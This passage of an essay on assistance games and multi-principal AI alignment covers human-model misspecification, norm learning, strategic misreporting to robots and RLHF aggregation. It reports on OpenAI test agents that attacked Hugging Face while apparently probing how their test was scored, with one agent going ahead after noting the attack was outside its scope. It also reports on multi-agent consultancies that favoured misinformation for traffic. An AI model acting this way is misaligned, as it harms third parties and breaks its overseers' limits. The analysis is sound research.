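With a confidence of 0.9, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a ranking score of 0.90, and one with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.34, so the false article comes first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations. A single model on the same task subtracted a penalty for misinformation, which still made up 20% of its recommendations, four times the limit. The team attracted 4.1 million views and the single model 2.7 million, so a client who looked only at traffic would have preferred the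 team.

Shen and colleagues blame the division of labour, because neither agent noticed what the other had written. They also tried 90 randomly chosen consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and the structure had little effect on the results. The agents' instructions mattered more. Adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered an otherwise ordinary team's ethics score without a proportionate gain for the business.

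The results warrant caution. The researchers designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict. The human raters' scores agreed only moderately with the graders' (a correlation of 0.57). Each of the 74 proposals had only one human rater, a crowdworker, so it is unknown how closely the raters would have agreed with one another. The experiment also ends when the proposal is finished, whereas at a real bank lawyers might then reject it or an executive might support it.

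### Hugging Face and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, a developer's agents harmed a company outside the arrangement. From July 11 to 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

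OpenAI could change everything about the agents, but it did not work out what they had done until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced it. Hugging Face knew about the attack earlier but had no control over the agents. In the two-agent model, the human sees every action the robot takes, but neither company saw everything the agents did.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Großmann quotes one agent's written reasoning, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope". The agent continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

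OpenAI had to answer for all of this because the agents couldn't. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach. Both are examples of the outside structure that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, and both affected the developer after the damage was done.

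In Gabriel and Keeling's terms, the AI system acted at society's expense, and Hugging Face was the part of society that suffered. There was no user, since this was a test. Unlike the robot on the ramp, which did what its owner wanted, the agents failed their principal as well as a bystander, because OpenAI hadn't wanted them to attack anyone.

Assistance games assume that the robot acts on whatever it learns about what the human wants. The attack raises a doubt about whether this would hold in practice, because the agent that Großmann quotes had already classified the attack as something its developers didn't intend, and it went ahead anyway. The attack doesn't test assistance games, though, because OpenAI hadn't built the agents to play one.

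## Whether a solution for one setting works in another

Suppose the shopping robot's maker offers the same machine to a hospital ward and a warehouse. The robot still uses the mathematics of the assistance game and the same human model, which is its assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. It also keeps whatever its designers assumed about local rules, such as how close it may come to someone's bed.

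The mathematics carries over easily because the definition of the game isn't specific to shopping. States, actions and rewards have already been used to describe paperclips, recipes and Minecraft houses, and a theorem about all such games also holds on a hospital ward. The dispute is about the human model and the local rules. The theorem doesn't provide a human model that fits nurses. AssistanceZero, for example, got its model of how people build from five Minecraft players.

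### Generators and courts

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the portability trap with Madeleine Akrich's study of French generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had planned for different electrical ports, but not for a village sharing one generator.

Akrich explained that designers build a "script" into a device, an expectation about how people will use it, and that the script works only if the people and equipment around the device are as the designer expected. A working mobile phone is useless where its owner's phone company has no roaming contract. Selbst and colleagues add that labelling a piece of code "fair" encourages others to reuse it without asking what it depended on. Labelling a robot "aligned" would carry the same risk. Andrus and colleagues trace the trap back to framing, when a researcher draws a boundary around one system and then wrongly assumes that the same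 boundary fits another setting.

Domain adaptation, a machine-learning technique for moving a model between settings, corrects only for changes in how often features and labels occur together. Two courts could have identical statistics, with the same kinds of defendant missing their hearings at the same rates, but respond differently to high scores. One court offers people with high scores a lift to the hearing, and the other jails them. Because the statistics match, domain adaptation would correct nothing, even though a defendant wrongly given a high score would be offered an unnecessary lift by the first court and jailed by the second.

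The designer could solve this by recording what each court does with a high score and adding it to the data, but she would have to know that it matters. Similarly, the French engineers could have allowed for shared generators if they had known about them.

### One wave in three places

The robot also has no labels to compare, because it never sees $\theta$. Suppose people can wave the robot on, and each person wants it either to hurry or to slow down. The robot starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Its makers studied people at home, who mostly wave it on when they want speed. A nurse often waves it on because a patient needs her. A warehouse worker whose manager is watching waves it on nine times in ten, whether she wants it to hurry or slow down, because she is afraid of looking slow. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

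| Who waves | Chance of a wave if she wants speed | Chance if she wants it slower | Correct belief that she wants speed, after three waves | Belief of a robot with the home model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home | 80% | 20% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 80% | 60% | 70% | 98% |
| Watched worker | 90% | 90% | 50% | 98% |

Suppose the worker wants the robot to slow down because it keeps clipping her heels. There is a 73% chance that she waves three times in a row, which makes the robot 98% sure of the wrong $\theta$. Each wave multiplies the odds of the wrong $\theta$ by four and each missing wave divides them by four, so with nine waves in ten, more data makes the robot practically certain of it. The mistake would be hard to notice from the data, because the home model predicts 80% waves from someone who wants speed, which is close to her actual rate of 90%.

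Retraining on warehouse data wouldn't solve this either. In the warehouse, workers give exactly the same waves whether or not they want speed. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what they do when the manager goes to lunch.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives some idea of how much a default model of people can harm a robot's inferences. The usual default is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones. The paper compares a robot that always assumes this with one that knows how each simulated person departs from it. Using the wrong model did far more damage to the robot's inferences than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes for the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far ahead for her to consider. The robot that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational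 infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. If it knew she was short-sighted, it would correctly infer little about the top reward.

### People who teach and people who don't

People in different settings also differ in whether they try to teach the robot. An owner with a new robot may make a point of showing it what she likes, whereas a nurse on a busy shift probably just does her job. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching it or to wrongly assume that she isn't. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic.

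In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass walks on it half the time, but a pedagogic one always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises that probability to 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot may avoid the grass unnecessarily.

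Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games in which both players get the same payoff. Write $u_{hr}$ for that payoff, where $h$ is 1 if the human is pedagogic and 0 if she is literal, and $r$ is 1 or 0 for the robot in the same way. Then

$$u_{11} \ge u_{10} \ge u_{00} \ge u_{01}.$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of human it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. So the worst pairing is a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

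"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" concludes that the literal robot is more robust, which is true of the worst case but not necessarily of the average. Suppose the pedagogic robot gets a payoff of 100 with users who teach and 45 with users who don't, while the literal robot gets 60 and 50. If half of all users teach, the pedagogic robot averages 72.5 and the literal one 55. A designer who knows nothing about her next customers might still prefer the literal robot, since its lowest payoff is 50 rather than 45.

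The experiment is more worrying for pedagogic robots. It used data from an earlier study in which 60 people, recruited online, moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. The robots then had to work out which of the eight functions each person was following.

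As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with teachers, though not significantly. When the teachers were simulated and behaved exactly as modeled, the pedagogic robot did better.

Real teachers evidently differed from the pedagogic model. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who weren't asked to teach, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead. People must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't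 identified.

A human model that predicts people better may not fix the problem. When Milli and Dragan tried one, the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also show that a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. Their example compares two models on nine observations of people with two possible goals. The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the second does, yet the second gives a higher probability to the people's true goals (4/27 against 1/8, worked out from the models' tables). The second model badly underestimates how often people with one goal take a certain action, but this doesn't harm inference because nobody with the other goal ever takes it. A maker who tunes its robot to predict nurses more accurately could therefore make it worse at inferring their goals.

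These results are also relevant to the extra round of reasoning that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac recommend, in which the robot becomes certain of a goal after one block. That reasoning depends on the person having thought about how a literal robot would respond. Some owners may do this at home, but it seems a lot to expect of someone on a night shift.

### How wrong the model can be

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found that tiny biases in behaviour can be constructed that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model gives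 a better guarantee. Their tests with simulated and human data supported the theory. This is encouraging for a move from one home to another, but it helps less with the warehouse, where the home model is off by 70 percentage points for a worker who wants the robot to slow down.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a learner that infers a reward from an expert in some environments and uses it in others. The learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, provided that a single reward close to the true one explains what the expert does in every environment. This condition allows for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task or more erratic than the learner assumes. The watched worker doesn't meet it, because her waves in the warehouse fit her manager's wishes, while at home she would behave according to her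 own.

People also change as they get used to a machine. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that their behaviour stays fixed over time. A model that suits a nurse in her first week with the robot may be wrong a few months later, even if she stays on the same ward.

The closest thing to a test of the worker's case involves annotators who are paid to check an AI system's output but may approve it without looking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes audits and a bonus to make checking worthwhile. The researchers also tested their method with deliberately wrong assumptions about what the annotators wanted and how burdensome they found the effort. On data from a Pew survey, it still gave tighter estimates of public opinion than methods that ignored incentives. So a rough model of why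 people behave as they do at work can be better than none, though the designers in this case already knew that pay was the problem.

Defenders can reply that a robot doesn't have to commit to one model. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recommends that a system keep a full range of possible rewards instead of settling on its best guess. She concedes that this doesn't help when people's feedback is systematically biased, because the system will still infer the wrong things.

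The robot could also be uncertain about the human model. Suppose it gives equal probability to the home model and the watched-worker model. After three waves it is 63% confident that the worker wants speed, compared with 98% under the home model alone. After ten waves its confidence falls to 57%, because so many waves are more typical of someone under supervision. This is an improvement, because an unsure robot has a reason to find out more before it speeds up. But it works only if somebody included the watched-worker model, and the robot still doesn't know what the worker wants. If it asks her in front of the manager, she will probably wave again.

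### Whose rules?

A robot that reads every gesture correctly could still behave badly on a hospital ward where everyone expects machines to wait outside the curtain. Researchers often fail to record whose expectations a system was built to meet. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed research on language processing from 2022 to 2025. Dönmez and Falenska used keywords, topic clusters and human readers to narrow 37,260 abstracts to 281 papers on how AI systems should behave in society. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified".

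The review also finds that papers frequently fail to define their target population clearly. This finding comes from a close reading of some of the papers, not a count, so it is unclear how many have the problem. According to Dönmez and Falenska, safety research often takes its standards from existing datasets without checking whether criteria developed for one population suit another. Work across languages often treats a language as a stand-in for a community, which would group a nurse in Lagos with a warehouse worker in Leeds.

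The review covers only English-language papers from one research community, and probably few of them concern assistance games. The omission still matters, because if nobody wrote down which people a system was meant for, a buyer can't tell whether she is moving it to a new setting.

### Rules about feathers

Designers could instead leave the rules unspecified and let the robot learn them from what people enforce. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduces this idea with the example of arrows made by the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them.

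A robot that learned arrow-making by working out which steps make an arrow fly would probably skip the smoked feathers, breaking rules that matter to the Awá. The evidence for these rules is how people treat the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and a length of 2.3 metres. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

The paper calls a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, and "important" if it does. It then uses a simulation to explain why groups might have silly rules. Each group had 100 members, some of whom always punished rule-breakers while the rest never did. Members met in pairs, one as the possible victim of an outsider and the other as a bystander. The outsider obeyed the rule only if the bystander was a punisher. With an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the outsider obeyed and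 lost 1 if he didn't. With a silly rule, she gained and lost nothing, but she still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lost a small amount each time to signal that they were punishers, and any member could leave the group for good.

When members already knew that 60% of the group were punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them collapsed more often. The researchers then made members unsure of the figure without changing it. A member's estimate still started at 60%, but one meeting with a non-punisher lowered it to 40%, at which point the member would expect to lose by staying. A confident member's estimate would have dropped only to 59%.

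Silly rules now helped, as long as signalling was only a small burden. When they governed nine in ten interactions, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members before stabilising. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. In both cases, silly rules let people find out, at little loss to themselves, whether others would enforce the important rules. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), extends the idea to agents that must learn to enforce and obey rules.

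For a robot, the distinction matters most when it can't follow every rule. Suppose staff on a hospital ward are expected to clean their hands and to greet the senior nurse first. In an emergency, a robot that gives both rules equal weight might follow each less carefully, when it should skip the greeting and still clean its hands. A robot should also expect greetings to differ at the next hospital and hand-cleaning to stay much the same.

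Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated human groups, and no AI system had to learn a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether language models can learn one. The study added a newcomer, run by a small model, to a pair of AI agents that discussed difficult exam questions and followed a secret rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning. The study used 48 such rules, chosen to be unlikely to appear in training data.

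Remembering the last ten discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to pick up the rules, even with help from a much stronger model. It did better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited its messages, but the results varied a lot with the kind of rule. The newcomer also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case the only real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the agents also favored triangles and the words "side" and "velmish", and the component wrote a rule requiring all four.

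Young children copy pointless actions too, but less when copying has a drawback. Wynn and colleagues gave copying a drawback for the models by limiting answers to 200 words and giving the other agents habits that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer's accuracy and rule-following fell sharply in most cases, and both dropped by more than half with the component's best model. The enforcers in these tests were AI agents that gave no reasons, whereas a person on a ward might tell the robot what it had done wrong. But people often show disapproval through silence or avoidance, and a robot that can't tell a rule from a habit would have trouble interpreting these reactions.

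Better learning wouldn't remove another assumption, that the robot ought to follow the rules people enforce. People need some power to enforce rules. The pedestrians in Seoul mostly stepped aside for delivery robots, so a robot watching for disapproval would have seen little reason to stop honking. In the warehouse, the manager does most of the enforcing, and a robot that learns from who gets told off will learn to hurry.

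## Whether a wider model can still be solved

One remedy for the warehouse robot is to make the worker a principal too, so that the robot has to learn what she wants as well as what her manager enforces. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, who helped devise the assistance game, have also helped widen it in this way. The best argument for doing so is that critics have shown what the model leaves out, but not that a mathematical model can't include it. To write down a wider model, a designer has to state whose wishes count and by how much, choices she would still make without a model but wouldn't record. Even a proof that something is impossible is useful, because she can learn from it what not to promise.

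Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make a similar case for the whole field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They expect much research to focus on agents with a common interest and want it complemented by work on mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

Whether the wider model is still tractable depends on whether "tractable" means that the problem can be stated precisely, that its solution comes with a guarantee, or that a computer can find the solution at a useful size. The original assistance game is tractable in the first two senses. As for computation, exact methods have solved games with a few recipes, and AssistanceZero has handled house-building in Minecraft, though without a guarantee that the pair of policies is optimal.

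### Several honest principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) defines a game in which one robot serves $N$ humans, each with a private reward function $R_h$ that may differ from the others'. The robot tries to maximize a combination of these rewards, $W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$, which the designer has to choose. $W$ could be the sum of everyone's payoffs, or the payoff of whoever does worst. If one plan gives two people 10 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the unequal plan has the higher sum and the equal plan has the higher minimum. The game is precise once the designer has chosen $W$, but it provides no reason to prefer either option.

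Suppose she chooses the sum and everyone honestly tries to maximize it. The coordinator from the two-agent proof still works in principle, but it now has to give each person a rule. With two people, the million or so rules in the earlier example become about a trillion pairs. Malik and colleagues' shortcut relied on the human knowing everything, so it doesn't carry over directly to two people who don't know each other's $\theta$.

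The robot can also remain ignorant when people are honest. Suppose it can work at full speed (A), at a moderate pace (B) or slowly (C). Principal 1 is the manager and principal 2 is the worker.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the manager | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value to the worker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

B gives the best total but is nobody's first choice. If the robot lets the two of them take turns setting the pace, he always sets A and she always sets C. The robot never sees anyone choose B, and if it settles on A or C, the total is at least 0.1 lower than under B on every later shift.

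Fickinger and colleagues prove that this can happen in what they call a bandit apprentice game. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with fixed but unknown payoffs. In their version, the humans know the payoffs, and the robot sees which option they choose but not what they gain. A robot that watches one perfectly rational human and then commits to an option loses nothing, but with several such humans, some payoffs make its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

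The robot would learn more from people who make mistakes. Suppose the manager chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is its value to him. He then chooses A 63% of the time, B 28% and C 9%. A robot that knows this rule can infer from the ratio of 63 to 28 that B is worth 0.4 less to him than A. But this works only if he isn't trying to influence the robot.

### Lying to the robot

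The robot could instead ask each person to score every option from 0 to 1, then pick the option with the highest total.

| Reports | Reported totals (A, B, C) | Robot picks | Manager gets | Worker gets | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.2, 1.3, 1.0 | B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Manager reports 0 for B | 1.2, 0.7, 1.0 | A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Worker also reports 0 for A | 1.0, 0.7, 1.0 | A or C by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

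The manager gains 0.4 by lying, and the worker loses 0.5. A smaller lie would also work, since any figure below 0.5 for B makes the robot pick A. If the worker retaliates, both do worse than if both had been honest. Making each person's numbers add up to 1, as in the bandit game, doesn't help. B then wins by 0.743 to 0.730, but the manager can still get A by giving it all his points.

A cleverer way of combining the reports wouldn't solve the problem in general. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, someone will sometimes do better by adjusting their move to what the others do. The theorem covers any procedure in which each person chooses a move and the moves determine the outcome, whether those moves are votes, reports or demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues can therefore apply it to a robot that learns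 from several people, provided those people care little about the demonstration itself.

In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that involve chance. The robot could toss a coin to decide whose favourite to follow, and nobody would have a reason to lie. In the example, the coin toss gives an average total of 1.1, less than the 1.2 that results from the manager's lie.

Economists often avoid Gibbard's result by using payments or by assuming that preferences have a simple shape. Fickinger and colleagues consider robots that take no payments, and they doubt that preferences about real tasks are simple enough. A second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that working out a good lie doesn't take too much computation under a common learning method, in which the robot matches the average of everyone's demonstrations. For that method,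 the result rules out another hope, that the computation would be too hard for people to lie well.

Suppose the manager wants the robot to spend 8 minutes out of 10 in the fast lane and the worker demonstrates 2. If the manager honestly demonstrates 8, the average of the two demonstrations is 5. To raise it to 8, he would have to demonstrate $2 \times 8 - 2 = 14$ minutes. He has only 10, so he demonstrates 10 and gets an average of 6. The general calculation is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly. In the researchers' grid world, one person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar tastes and by exaggerating when their tastes differed.

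The second paper compares this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from users' messages, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending extreme messages that moved the compromise towards what they wanted. Fickinger and colleagues think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where senders would have faced consequences for such messages.

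### When lying is expensive

The Tay example suggests remedying this by learning from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose the robot follows a vote among the manager and two colleagues and breaks ties at random. One colleague votes for B and the other for C. If the manager votes for A, the three-way tie is worth $(1 + 0.6 + 0)/3$, or about 0.53, to him. If he votes for B, it wins and he gets 0.6, so he should vote for B even though he prefers A.

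Now suppose he votes by working a shift at the pace he chooses. Working at B instead of A would lose him 0.4 on that shift and gain him only 0.07 from the robot's shift afterwards, so he stays honest.

Fickinger and colleagues prove several results of this kind. If each person demonstrates often enough before the robot acts once, honesty is the best plan whatever the others do. For someone with the manager's payoffs, six demonstrations are enough in this sort of vote. They also calculate how often lying can pay with three voters and three options. It can pay for a third of all possible payoffs when people merely announce their votes, but for only a ninth when one demonstration matters as much as one action by the robot. (Their first paper implies two ninths, but a direct calculation supports the figure in the second.)

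The protection weakens as the robot does more work. If it works ten shifts for each one the manager demonstrates, he gains 0.67 by lying and loses 0.4, so lying benefits him again. Most buyers would want a robot to work for much longer than they spent training it.

Demonstrations also keep people honest only about their first choices. The manager's original lie concerned B, his second choice, and he would work every shift at A whether or not he wanted to hide B's value. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that lets a person benefit from each option only the first time she chooses it, which gives her a reason to go through the options from best to worst. An option scores 1 when she chooses it first, 1/2 when she chooses it second, and so on. Half the time the robot picks an option purely at random, and otherwise it is more likely to pick options with higher scores.

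In the warehouse, the robot chooses A and C with a probability of about 35% each, and B with a probability of only 30%. The expected total is 1.16, or 89% of the best possible. The general guarantee is much weaker. With $M$ options, the best total can exceed the robot's expected total by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{M \log M}$. For 100 options, this is about 21, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

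### Principals who disagree about the facts

The manager and the worker may also disagree about how often the robot clips people's heels. When people share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights aren't enough when beliefs differ.

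In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide a cake equally or give it all to one of them. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half is worth 20. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, more than the 20 they would get from half.

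No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's payoff has weight $r$ and Bob's has $1-r$, giving her the cake scores $30r$, giving it to him scores $30(1-r)$, and dividing it scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the cake when $r$ is below 1/3, gives it to Alice when $r$ is above 2/3, and divides it in between, whatever its colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two choices tie, but breaking the tie by colour can't give both of them 27.

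Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop the rule that replaces fixed weights. After the robot has taken actions $a$ and made observations $o$, the weight of principal $j$ becomes

$$w_j' \propto w_j \, P_j(o \mid a),$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that this person's beliefs gave to the observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake multiplies hers by 0.9 and his by 0.1. Her new weight is 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them.

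The computation remains manageable after this step. The robot can plan as if a hidden coin toss had put it either in the world Alice believes in, with her wishes, or in the world Bob believes in, with his. This is a single POMDP, and its number of hidden states is the sum of Alice's and Bob's rather than the product.

Desai and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves failed. The robot first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. By then the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, of its starting value. In another run the robot slipped on its first move, so the first principal's weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

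Such a policy may still be bad for the principals, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If the true chance of red is $p$, Alice gets $30p$ on average and Bob gets $30(1-p)$. Their total is always 30, but dividing the cake would give them 40. At even odds, each gets 15 on average instead of the 20 they would get by dividing it. The policy is Pareto-optimal under the theorem only because the theorem uses the principals' own beliefs, at least one of which is badly wrong.

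Shifting weights would also be hard to defend in the warehouse. Suppose the worker thinks the robot clips somebody on 20% of trips, while the manager thinks it does so on 5%. After ten trips without an accident, her weight falls from 50% to 15%. The trips are some evidence that she overestimated the danger, but she cares as much as before about not being hit.

The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and accept the policy in advance. On the lake, the losing principal's expectations fell sharply once the robot turned away, and Desai and colleagues recognize that a person in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell leave to future research the case where principals can still act after the robot starts work.

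### A crowd treated as one person

Companies that train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combine many people's judgments into one reward model, as if a single person had made them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the effects of this, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the data the reward model receives, such as who gave the feedback.

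The standard method assumes that there is one utility function $u$, and that people prefer option $a$ to option $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the feedback has hidden context, the learned utility ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs chosen at random, and a model flexible enough to learn any utility function.

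The manager and the worker disagree on every comparison, so each of the three options is preferred equally often and the learned reward can't distinguish B from the other two. Their comparisons don't record how strongly they prefer one option to another.

In larger groups, the option that wins every head-to-head vote may not get the highest reward. Suppose three of five workers prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the other options by three votes to two. But A's average share of the vote is 60%, and B's is 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model will therefore rate B highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over a head-to-head winner among the known failures of the Borda count.

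B may well be the better compromise. But if the company had never shown anyone C, the reward model would have scored A above B. So the choice between A and B depends on what else the company happened to include, and that dependence is hard to justify to the people who gave the feedback.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which the learned reward harms a minority. A chatbot helps students apply to university, and most of its users come from wealthy families. They prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users are wealthy and each gains 1 from not reading about the grant, while each of the rest loses 20 from not hearing about it. Leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons but causes an average net loss of 3.2 per user, because the average gain is 0.8 and the average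 loss is 4.

As in the warehouse, someone who knows how the system combines feedback may gain by giving false answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that makes disagreement visible, though it doesn't remove this incentive. The model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model detected the conflict, and penalizing answers with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often it favoured responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In the Pell Grant example, somebody would still have to decide whether 20% of users should outweigh 80%.

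### How many messages agreement takes

People and AI systems that start with different beliefs could also try to talk until they agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how long this would take for $N$ agents, human or artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until their estimates of each objective differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure below $\delta$. If no task has more than $D$ states, the number of messages they need is at most of the order

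$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. The number of states is a bigger problem, since a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states.

By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. In the assistance game, the human and the robot are assumed to share the prior $P_0$. This assumption accounts for part of the game's simplicity, and it would be unrealistic even with one user.

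An upper bound on the number of messages shows how many will be enough, and an actual conversation might be much shorter. But Nayebi also gives a lower bound, which implies that no method of communication can avoid the difficulty when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. With noisy messages and limited computing power, the number of steps can grow exponentially. Nayebi suggests looking for tasks with enough structure that the agents don't have to consider every state.

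The theorem concerns agreement about the values of given functions. After enough messages, the manager and the worker could agree almost exactly on how much each of them values each pace and still disagree about how fast the robot should go.

### Organizations that make their own rules

Institutions are harder to add because they set rules for other people. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who would let another car into his lane if he could be sure it wouldn't stay there. A law or a navigation app might provide that assurance. To include such an institution, a modeller has to represent who makes the rule, who enforces it, and what each gains.

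Economists have a model for part of this, in which several principals each design rules for the same people. Each principal acts on what these people report, and its rules have to give them a reason to report honestly. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) includes an example in which two such principals can't reach a stable outcome. In the office example, these could be the software firm and the insurer, each choosing A, B or C after hearing from the claims handler.

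If the insurer always chooses C, the firm does best to let its choice between A and B depend on the handler's report. The insurer then does best to do the same. But once the insurer might choose A or B, the firm can no longer use the report and keep the handler honest, so it does best to choose C every time. The insurer then does best to always choose C as well, and the cycle repeats.

The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1982 that a weaker kind of stability, called a quasi-equilibrium, always exists if there are finitely many decisions and kinds of people. In the example, the firm could still gain by departing from it, but the departure is unsafe because it stops working if there is any chance that the insurer will choose A or B. The theorem doesn't imply that a quasi-equilibrium is good for the handler, let alone for the man with the burst pipe.

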